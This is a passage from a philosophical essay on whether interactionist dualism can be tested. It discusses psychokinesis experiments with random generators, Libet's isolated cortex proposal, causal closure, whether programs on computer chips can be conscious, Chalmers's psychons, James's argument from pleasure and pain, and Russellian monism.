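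In *Reexamining Psychokinesis*, Radin, Nelson and colleagues defend the effect and reject the assumption that a mind shifts the probability of every bit by the same amount. They imagine 1,000 experienced meditators who each prepare for four weeks to influence a single bit, with something like a scholarship at stake, and compare them with a student who has no interest in the outcome and is given 1,000 bits generated in a thousandth of a second. The three largest studies used a generator 10,000 times faster than earlier ones in the same laboratory, and contained over 210 times as many bits as the other 377 studies together. If effort per bit matters, those three studies should not carry the most weight.

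On this view, what stays constant is a study's *z*, the number of standard errors by which its result departs from chance. In a study with *N* bits and a shift of *d*,

*z = 2·√N·d*

If *z* is always 1, the shift is 0.005 in a study of 10,000 bits and 0.0005 in a study of a million. A larger study would be no better at detecting the effect, so the trial numbers in the table would not apply. Selective publication produces the same pattern, because researchers choose what to publish by looking at *z*. The simulation by Bösch and colleagues requires 1,544 unpublished studies, about 26 for each of the 59 authors in the field. Radin and colleagues asked researchers how many studies they had left unpublished, and the average answer was one. This suggests that 1,544 is too high, although people's recollections of their own failures are not strong evidence.

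A single large study with rules fixed beforehand avoids this dispute. In *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch (2018) tested 12,571 people online. Each person listened to a relaxation exercise meant to make them optimistic, then saw 100 pictures. A quantum generator in the university's computer centre chose whether each picture was pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers had decided to stop when the data were ten times more probable with an effect than without one, or the reverse. They stopped with the evidence in favour of no effect. Of the nearly 1.26 million pictures shown, 50.02 per cent were pleasant, with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. This excludes a 0.51 probability of a pleasant picture, but not quite a probability of 0.501.

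Maier and colleagues then noticed that the running average had risen and fallen several times, and suggested that a mental effect might oscillate as it dies away. Grote (2018), in a commentary on the study, calculated that chance alone would produce such variation about a third of the time. The idea of an oscillation came from earlier experiments with smokers, in which, Dechamps (2018) reports, an apparent effect disappeared in a preregistered replication. Maier and colleagues note that if an effect vanishes because people try to confirm it, as a related theory holds, nobody could distinguish it from an effect that never existed. An oscillation, by contrast, can be tested if its defenders say in advance how fast it will be.

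Even a perfect null result with these machines would count only against theories in which minds bias chance events in general, not against interactionism itself. Someone who thinks that pain acts on motor cells need not expect it to act on a distant machine, any more than they expect it to move a neighbour's hand. A convincing positive result would help interactionism more than a null result would hurt it, because it would show that minds can shift physical probabilities somewhere.

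One advantage of testing generators instead of brains is that no nerves connect a generator to the participant, so a real effect would be hard to explain in ordinary ways. In an intact brain, a cell that behaved differently when the person was in pain would not be surprising, because it receives signals from other cells that also behave differently then.

### Libet's slab of cortex

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet designed an experiment on living brain tissue with no nerves connecting it to the rest of the brain. Libet worked for decades with awake neurosurgical patients, according to Closer To Truth's *Libet's Conscious Mental Field*. He proposed that brain activity produces a "conscious mental field", which has the property of conscious experience and can act back on neurons (Libet 1996). Popper had made a similar suggestion, that conscious experiences interact with the electromagnetic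 fields that neurons produce.

In the plan Libet published in 1994, a surgeon cuts every nerve connection between a small slab of cortex and the rest of the brain, leaving the slab in place with its blood supply. The patient is awake, and the slab is tissue the surgeon was going to remove anyway. Because the isolated slab tends to fall quiet, experimenters restore its activity before stimulating it and asking the patient to report any sensation. If the patient reports one, Libet would conclude that the mental field carried the signal out of the slab, since no nerve could have.

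Experimenters could stimulate the slab on a random half of the trials and ask the patient to guess which ones. About 200 guesses would be enough to detect a patient who was right 60 per cent of the time. Finding a surgeon and a suitable patient is harder than collecting the guesses, and nobody appears to have done the experiment.

If the patient did feel something, the experimenters would first have to check for stray current, uncut fibres and chemicals seeping across the cut. They would also have to consider ordinary electric fields. *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields* (2016), which compares Libet's theory with similar ones, mentions Johnjoe McFadden's proposal that the electromagnetic fields of neurons firing together are the basis of consciousness. Those fields could also cross a cut. Experimenters could test whether they caused the feeling by measuring the slab's electric field and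 then reproducing it artificially.

If the patient felt nothing, Libet's defenders could say that the slab was too small or its activity was of the wrong kind. *Reflections on the interaction of the mind and brain* (Libet, 2006) defines the field as the product of "appropriate activities of billions of neurons", and a square centimetre of human cortex contains only about ten million. For the test to put the theory at risk, they would have to say beforehand how large the slab must be and what activity counts as appropriate. Wilson and Shadish cite conditions under which scientists can provisionally accept that there is no effect. The theory must state the circumstances in which the effect should occur, and the experiment must meet them. The researchers must rule out anything that might hide the effect, use valid measures, and run enough trials to detect an effect of the expected size. Libet's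 plan comes closer to meeting these conditions than most interactionists have come, because it names a place, a procedure and an outcome.

### Searching an intact brain

In an intact brain, an experimenter has to subtract everything that ordinary causes contribute, as when recovering a hidden variable from recordings. Dimitrijević suggests looking for correlations between neural events that no known force explains. There should also be a local fall in entropy with no compensating rise elsewhere, because the mind would be sorting events as Maxwell's demon sorts molecules. Dimitrijević gives the example of twenty particles divided equally between two states, where half of the particles have some extra property. Each state starts with five of these special particles, and later one has seven and the other three. Chance would put seven or more in that state about 9 per cent of the time, so the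 change would be weak evidence. With 200 particles, chance would almost never produce a split of 70 to 30. But Dimitrijević's proposal does not say where in the brain to look. The search is meant to find the place, so finding nothing in any one region would not refute the theory.

Avshalom Elitzur, a physicist who dislikes dualism but thinks there is a scientific argument for it, looks for consciousness's influence on the brain in what people say. If consciousness is identical to a brain process, then people who are baffled because the two seem different are making a mistake, and neuroscientists should be able to find its cause. Elitzur argues that they never will, because consciousness itself causes the bafflement. A complete physical explanation of why people say they are baffled would refute this. But Elitzur sets no deadline for finding one, so its absence so far is only weak evidence,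 as is Cucu's claim that nobody has found what starts a voluntary action.

Even if one of these searches succeeded, recordings alone could not show that the influence was mental. To connect it with feeling, an experimenter needs rules for judging from someone's behaviour or brain whether they are conscious, such as the rule that people who sincerely say they are in pain are in pain. Chalmers calls these rules "preexperimental bridging principles" in a passage quoted in *The measurement of consciousness*. No experiment can establish the first such rule, because checking it would require another way of telling who is in pain.

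### Are physicalists any better off?

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, turn the charge of untestability against physicalists and everyone else who accepts causal closure. Their argument has four premises:

1. A theory of consciousness that respects closure changes nothing in what natural science says about physical events.
2. Researchers must store or transmit the result of any experiment, even if only as ink on paper or sound in the air.
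3. Physical events determine what they have stored.
4. If two theories allow exactly the same results in every experiment, no experiment can distinguish them.

Let *P* be all the physical events that a finished natural science would describe, and *d(P)* the data that those events leave on a hard disk. These data are a pattern of magnetisation, so *P* determines them. All theories that respect closure accept *P*, so they all imply that the disk will hold *d(P)*. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that no experiment can distinguish such theories from one another, and that closure is therefore unscientific.

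For example, suppose one theory identifies pain with activity in brain region X and another with activity in region Y. A person with a hand in hot water presses a button for as long as it hurts. Researchers numb region X, and the person lets go of the button. Supporters of the first theory say the pain has stopped, and supporters of the second say it continues but the person can no longer report it. If both sides accept the same account of how the brain works, both expected the person to let go.

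The premises about storage are hard to object to. Kleiner and Hartmann apply them even to introspection, since other scientists can't use what a person notices until that person reports it.

The premise about closure limits the theorem to theories that are right about every physical event they mention. *P* contains what natural science will eventually get right, which nobody yet knows. Suppose that the supporters of X also predict activity in X whenever someone reports pain, and recordings show that X is silent during some of these reports. Their theory then includes a physical event that never happened, so it does not fit into *P* and does not respect closure in the sense that the proof requires. Experiments can eliminate theories that make such mistakes, and most experiments on rival theories of consciousness try to do this. Kleiner and Hartmann allow that experiments may reveal these mistakes,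 but that makes their conclusion much less alarming for working scientists.

Closure can still be a scientific claim, because discovering a basic mental quantity that moves brain cells would refute it, unless "physical" simply means "acts on matter". A claim can be testable even if no test can distinguish between some of the theories built on it. Scientists often choose between such theories on other grounds, such as simplicity.

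A physicalist might add that nobody has this worry about temperature, which depends on the motion of molecules as pain depends on neurons. Kleiner and Hartmann reply that anyone who changes their theory of how temperature relates to molecules must also change what they say about the molecules, whereas someone can switch from X to Y without changing what they say about any neuron. The physicalist can answer that "pain" means whatever makes people withdraw their hands and complain, so experiments can discover which region does this. That would settle the matter in favour of X, but only because the definition serves as a bridging principle. A dualist, who uses "pain" to mean the feeling, would not accept that definition.

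Part of the charge still holds, because once two theories agree about everything physical, only a bridging principle can decide between them. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe a related difficulty for theories that predict experience from brain recordings and check the prediction against reports. If the recordings can change while the reports stay the same, any theory with enough content to be interesting will at some point predict a new experience that the report contradicts, and so will fail. If the recordings and reports always change together, the predictions can never conflict with the reports, so nothing could refute the theory.

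Kleiner and Hartmann propose abandoning closure and requiring theories to state how consciousness affects reports. An interactionist who writes down the coupling *g·m* does both and makes a claim about the brain that experiments could refute. But the argument about storage applies whenever two theories agree about physical events. A rival theory could use the same equations and still treat *m* as unfelt, so abandoning closure doesn't provide a test of whether *m* is felt.

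### Computer chips

If consciousness changes what a physical system does, then a system that allows no such changes can't be conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, apply this to computers. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system develops differently over time from what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. Engineers design computer chips to carry out a specified computation, test them, and prevent or correct any departures from the specification. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, programs on these chips are not conscious, because a conscious program would make its chip depart from the specification. Brains have no specification to follow, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Kleiner and Ludwig give reasons for thinking that consciousness is dynamically relevant, but do not claim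 to have established it.

Kleiner and Ludwig also answer several objections. Real chips make occasional errors, which might give a mind room to act, but the errors are mostly random, and they expect consciousness to have systematic effects. A chip that used genuine randomness would let a mind choose individual outcomes, as long as the mind didn't change the probabilities. They doubt that this is enough, for much the same reason that a pain that never alters the statistics could not help to move the hand. They are less sure about quantum computers, because engineers may be unable to exclude an influence that acts through measurement, as in Chalmers and McQueen's theory.

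One could also object that a chip treats a range of voltages as a 1, so a mental influence could vary the voltage within that range without changing any bit. *The case for neurons* defines the question as whether the *computation* is conscious, which excludes this possibility. Someone who thinks the material also matters could reject that definition.

Physicalists have a better reason to resist. Kleiner and Ludwig present dynamical relevance as neutral between physicalism and its rivals, but they prove that if consciousness is relevant at the level of neurons or computations, it is relevant at every lower level, down to quantum theory. A physicalist who thinks pain is a process in the brain can say that pain moves the hand while every particle does exactly what quantum theory predicts. Such a pain is not dynamically relevant on the formal definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It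 applies to interactionists who think a mind always changes what its physical system does. If they believe that a program on an ordinary chip can be in pain, they have to name something the chip does that its design doesn't account for, which an engineer would consider a fault.

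## Whether calling the quantity mental explains anything

Even if no experiment can show that *m* is mental, a dualist could defend the claim as part of the best explanation of what people do. An objector who replies that the claim explains nothing may be objecting to the variable, arguing that scientists can explain everything the brain does without *m*. Or the objector may accept that the brain's laws contain *m* but object to the label "mental", arguing that an unfelt quantity with the same couplings would explain just as much.

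If recordings showed motor cells behaving differently from what one would predict from the rest of the brain, that would be a reason to add a variable, but not a reason to call it mental. Similarly, a detective has no reason to believe in a second burglar if one could have done everything. Two sets of footprints would be a reason to believe in a second burglar, but not a reason to believe that this burglar is left-handed.

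### Dropping a link from the chain

Carroll considers mental states that influence behaviour but depend entirely on the physical situation. A physical state *P* inevitably leads to a mental state *M*, which inevitably leads to some behaviour *B*:

*P → M → B*

Since *P* settles *M*, anyone who knows *P* can predict *B* without mentioning *M*, so the chain shortens to

*P → B*

Physicists similarly eliminate quantities that add nothing independent to a calculation. Carroll concludes that mental states of this kind might as well have no effect on behaviour.

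In the toy model of the hand in hot water, suppose that the pain is always exactly twice the activity of the heat-sensing cells, so that *m = 2s*, and that *g*, the coupling from pain to motor cells, is 0.1. Then *g·m* equals 0.2·*s*, and the law for the motor cells becomes

*db/dt = f(b, s) + 0.2·s*

Pain no longer appears in the shorter law, but a cause that we can leave out of a prediction may still be a cause. Someone who knocks over the first domino in a row can predict that the last will fall without mentioning those in between, yet the last would stay up if they were missing. The shorter law also keeps the extra 0.2·*s*. If *f* already contains everything that known physics implies, this term departs from known physics whether or not anyone mentions pain, and a physicalist would have to accept a new law for brain cells.

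Many interactionists would also deny that the brain's present state determines the pain, and under the original toy laws it doesn't. In that case, the chain shortens only if *P* includes the brain's past.

The complaint about the variable is therefore right if *f* alone correctly predicts the activity of the motor cells. Neuroscientists have so far found nothing that requires an extra term. The complaint therefore fits the present evidence, but new recordings could refute it.

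### Smart's appeal to simplicity

In 1959, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote that he found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics could explain everything except sensations (quoted in Lycan 2009, *Giving Dualism its Due*). He admitted that this was largely a confession of faith, but he also argued that physicalism is simpler. If each kind of sensation goes with a particular kind of brain state, the simplest explanation is that the sensation is the brain state. A dualist needs two things where the physicalist needs one, plus laws to connect them.

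Lycan has been a materialist for forty years and says he cannot take dualism very seriously, but he does not find the argument from simplicity convincing. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another only when nearly everything else about them is equal. Dualists deny that it is, because pain does not seem anything like the activity of cells.

Lycan also says nobody ever found Smart's correlations. There are no "Frenchman" neurons, for example, that fire in everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. This example is a little unfair to Smart, who never claimed such correlations for beliefs, as Lycan concedes in a note. They are more plausible for sensations, and Mørch reports that brain scans have revealed detailed correlations between particular conscious states and brain states. But interactionists expect correlations too, since they think the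 brain causes pain.

Mills replies that simplicity would favour materialism if the only reason to believe in non-physical mental events were that they explained physical ones. Dualists usually argue from what is conceivable instead. Lycan makes a related point, that minds are "not explanatory posits at all". Geologists who infer a hidden fault from a series of earthquakes should give up the fault if something simpler explains the earthquakes. People don't infer their own toothaches from their groans, so a simpler explanation of the groans wouldn't give them the same reason to stop believing in the toothaches.

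That is a good reason to believe in toothache, but physicalists believe in toothache too. To show that it isn't physical, dualists need the argument from conceivability, whose best-known version is about zombies. A zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that behaves in the same way but feels nothing. As Mørch sets it out, Chalmers's argument is that zombies are conceivable, that what is conceivable in the right way is possible, and that if zombies are possible, physicalism is false. The last step relies on the principle that if a thing is nothing more than what it consists of, the two can't be separated. For example, if a statue of David is nothing more than a piece of marble in a certain shape, that marble can't have that shape without the statue being there. Likewise, if pain is nothing more than a brain state, that brain state can't exist without pain.

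Physicalists usually question the step from conceivable to possible. Someone who has never studied geometry may find it conceivable that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 200 degrees. Dualists answer that we know what pain is by feeling it, so we aren't ignorant of pain in the way that person is ignorant of geometry. Carroll uses the same step against dualism. It also seems conceivable that physical processes are all there is to consciousness, so by that step it is possible, and if it is possible, zombies are impossible. Carroll doesn't expect either argument to persuade anyone who already accepts the other.

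If the two arguments cancel out, they may leave the kind of tie that Lycan says simplicity can break. But a dualist who finds zombies much easier to conceive than physical consciousness will not agree that there is a tie.

Mills's reply gives dualists a reason to call pain non-physical that is unrelated to explaining behaviour, so it gives the word "mental" no explanatory role. It also makes the complaint about the label harder to answer, because someone who can imagine a brain working in exactly the same way without feeling can presumably imagine *m* working in the same way without feeling too.

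### Psychons that feel nothing

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) objects to the label "mental" using the example of psychons, the units of mind that Eccles thought act on the brain. Suppose that psychons exist and that they are what has experiences. A scientist could describe how they affect brain processes and one another without mentioning that they have experiences. We can then imagine psychons that do all the same things but feel nothing. The people whose brains they acted on would still pull their hands out of hot water and say "that hurts". Chalmers concludes that interactionism is no better at giving experience a role than a property dualism that leaves physics unchanged.

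The toy laws likewise contain *m* only as a number, and their predictions do not depend on what that number measures or in what unit.

If Chalmers is right, interactionism loses much of its appeal. Koksvik argues that it has a decisive advantage over epiphenomenalism, partly because epiphenomenalism conflicts with such widespread intuitions. Someone who says they pulled their hand out of the water because it hurt would hardly be satisfied to learn that a psychon moved the hand and the pain was incidental.

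But a property left out of a causal story may still affect what happens. A hotel porter can say that the key on hook 12 opens room 12 without mentioning the key's shape, even though the key turns the lock because of its shape. Chalmers's argument depends on the further claim that we could take away the experience without changing anything the psychons do. The key's shape can't be taken away like this, because nothing left would open the door.

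An interactionist who identifies *m* with the felt intensity of the pain can say that without the feeling there would be no *m* to act on the motor cells. An unfelt quantity with the same couplings would be a different quantity with the same effects, much as a hairpin can sometimes open a lock in place of its key.

Chalmers replies that if the laws of psychons leave out the fact that psychons are experiential by nature, the laws of physics may equally leave out the fact that particles are. A property dualist could then claim the same kind of role for experience without adding psychons to physics. On this reply, pain may be a cause, but interactionism isn't the only view on which it can be one. The complaint about the label still largely stands, because mentioning the feeling doesn't help to explain how the hand moves.

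Calling the quantity pain tells us that somebody is suffering, even if it doesn't help predict behaviour. A theory that predicted every movement of the hand but left out the suffering would be incomplete. Physicalists who believe in pain would agree, because they think a full account of the brain would include it. So dualists aren't the only ones who can use the label this way.

### James on pleasure and pain

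William James thought that the way pleasures and pains feel helps explain how animals behave. Burning and suffocation harm us and feel bad, while eating and breathing keep us alive and usually feel good. Natural selection can have produced this match only if feelings affect behavior, so that an animal that enjoyed being burnt would stay in the fire and die. Otherwise it would behave exactly like an animal that hated being burnt, and selection couldn't favor either one.

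The physicist Kent has taken up James's argument. Consciousness seems very well designed to encourage useful behaviour, and Kent finds such fine-tuning implausible if consciousness does nothing. Partly for this reason, Kent puts the chance of new physical laws connected with consciousness at 0.2, and the chance that such laws would allow an effective "consciousness meter" at 0.15. But known physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effect would have to be subtle.

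But interactionists, as mentioned earlier, also need a law on which pain causes avoidance and not pursuit. Comparing the two possible laws shows why:

| Law | How burning feels | What happens to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Pain causes withdrawal, pleasure causes staying | Painful | It withdraws and survives |
| Pain causes withdrawal, pleasure causes staying | Pleasant | It stays and dies |
| Pain causes staying, pleasure causes withdrawal | Painful | It stays and dies |
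| Pain causes staying, pleasure causes withdrawal | Pleasant | It withdraws and survives |

The survivors avoid fire under either law, but under the second they enjoy being burnt and still run away from it. Natural selection therefore explains why our feelings fit our needs only if we already assume a law that pain causes avoidance. Mørch attributes this reply to the philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi. They add that an epiphenomenalist can explain the match just as well by positing a law that the brain states causing avoidance also cause pain. Physicalists likewise have to explain why those brain states amount to pain and not pleasure.

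The same problem arises for other experiences. An intention to raise an arm usually comes before the arm goes up, not before a leg moves, and people who say they are seeing red are usually experiencing red. Interactionists can say that the experience causes the movement or the words, but they still need a law that pairs each experience with the right movement or words. Kent accepts James's argument but admits that he still struggles even to sketch a theory in which consciousness has effects and the match makes sense.

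Interactionists could say that the law isn't arbitrary, because pain repels us by its nature. Being in pain means being in a state one wants to end, so nothing could feel exactly like pain and yet attract us. Some philosophers, including Mørch, think that our experience of agency and motivation shows us what causal power is. If they are right, the way pain feels could explain why it drives the hand out of the water. Calling the quantity mental would then help explain its effects in a way that calling a quantity "charge" doesn't, since nothing we know about charge in itself explains why two electrons repel each other.

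Some people with damage to particular parts of the brain say they feel pain but do not mind it. If they describe their experience correctly, a person can have the feeling without the wish to escape it. An interactionist would have to say that their feeling lacks something that ordinary pain has.

The nature of pain also can't explain which cells it acts on. In the part of the brain that controls movement, the neurons for the arm lie close to those for the fingers and the shoulder, and they differ mainly in where their fibres lead. To get the hand out of the water, *m* has to affect the right neurons. The awfulness of pain might explain why it tends to make the person escape, but it doesn't explain why *m* would be any better than an unfelt influence at reaching a particular group of cells.

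The label would explain more if *m* were purposeful, meaning that it acted on whichever cells would end the pain. If it did this before the rest of the brain could have learned which movement brought relief, researchers could predict its effects better by thinking of it as pain than as a number with a fixed coupling.

### Russell on what physics leaves out

Bertrand Russell's view of physics suggests a different defence, that the complaint about the label applies to every quantity. Physicists explain charge by saying that opposite charges attract and like charges repel, and mass by saying that it resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Mørch compares this with mathematics, where all we know about the number 2 is how it relates to other numbers, such as being larger than 1 and half of 4. If physics describes only roles, a physicist can describe everything an electron does without saying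 what charge is in itself, just as Chalmers can describe everything a psychon does without mentioning experience.

The comparison with charge is imperfect. "Charge" may only name whatever plays a certain role, so an explanation that describes the role would leave nothing out. But "pain" also names a feeling, and the objector thinks the feeling adds nothing to the explanation.

Russell's followers answer that a role needs something to play it, as software needs hardware to run on. Otherwise, they argue, nothing would distinguish the physical world from a mathematical object with the same structure. Some philosophers of physics reply that physical relations are causal and mathematical ones are not, so the physical world can consist of relations alone. If Russell's followers are right, charge also has a nature that isn't described by its equations. "Pain" would then be no more problematic a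 term than "charge", but the feeling would not be any more useful for predicting what the hand does.

Russellian monism builds a theory of consciousness on this idea. In this theory, experience, or something simpler from which experience arises, plays the roles that physics describes. The activity of the brain cells has an inner nature, and pain is part of that nature or arises from it. The theory adds no variable and no term *g·m* to the toy model, and it leaves every equation of physics unchanged.

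Russellian monists can accept what Mørch calls the broad version of causal closure, on which physical laws cover all the causal relations needed to explain physical events. They deny only that the things standing in those relations are purely physical. Pain can then help move a hand without interfering with known physics, because it belongs to the processes that physics describes.

In Preposterous Universe, Carroll argues that consciousness would explain nothing about behaviour even if it were the underlying nature of matter. He imagines two worlds in which matter behaves identically, one purely physical and the other with consciousness as its underlying nature. People in both worlds say that they are conscious, and the same movements of particles explain why they say it. The panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff replies that consciousness does explain behaviour in the second world, because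 that world is made of it.

Carroll compares this to two identical coffee cups, one on a wooden table and the other on an iron table. The iron holds up its cup, but the cup doesn't stay up because the table is iron, since wood works just as well. This is a good argument against the claim that experience explains why people behave one way rather than another. It doesn't show that experience does nothing, because a table has to be made of something, and the cup on the iron table would fall if the iron vanished.

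### Why an interactionist might refuse

Russellian monism lets interactionists keep pain as a cause without predicting any failure of known physics, but they would have to give up the claim that pain makes events differ from what physical laws alone would lead us to expect. The broad version of closure rules out the separate coupling *g·m*. Some people may have become dualists because it seems obvious that the hand would have stayed in the water without the pain. They may feel that pain is still called a cause in this theory, but without what mattered to them about its being one.

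Russellian monism also has trouble explaining how many tiny experiences could make up a single pain. Physics attributes its basic properties to particles and fields, so on the usual version of the theory the basic experiences are tiny and belong to particles. James illustrated the difficulty with twelve people who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, it seems conceivable that billions of particles each have a simple experience without anyone having a headache. Mørch points out that this resembles the gap between brain and experience that leads people to reject physicalism. If the tiny experiences instead cause the headache without making it up, monists face the same question as dualists about whether the headache acts on the brain.

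Russellian monism does not explain the match between how pain feels and what it does, which impressed James, either. If pleasure and pain could each play the role that pain now plays in the brain, the equations would be the same whichever one played it. Monists, like interactionists, need to say that the way pain feels suits it to its role.

An interactionist can use Russell's idea without accepting the rest. The equation for *m* describes its role, and the interactionist can say that the felt intensity of the pain plays this role. Electrons then don't need to have experiences, and nobody has to explain how small experiences combine, because *m* already has a single value for the whole person. But this adds a new quantity to the laws of the brain, and there is so far no evidence for it.

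Carroll makes two objections to comparing consciousness with charge, but neither undermines this use of the comparison. He objects first that charge affects how particles move, whereas panpsychists often say that consciousness changes nothing in physics. Interactionists, however, say that *m* does affect how matter moves. He also objects that an electron's charge never changes, whereas experiences do. But the strength of a magnetic field changes too, and physicists know no more about what a magnetic field is in itself than about what charge is.

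A physicalist can still ask why what plays the role of *m* should be the feeling and not some unfelt cause of it. Russellian monists usually answer that experience is the only inner nature we know, and that we shouldn't invent an unknown one when a known one would do. This argument is weak for electrons, since we have no other sign that they feel anything, but it would be stronger for *m* if the values researchers inferred from the brain rose and fell with the pain people reported.
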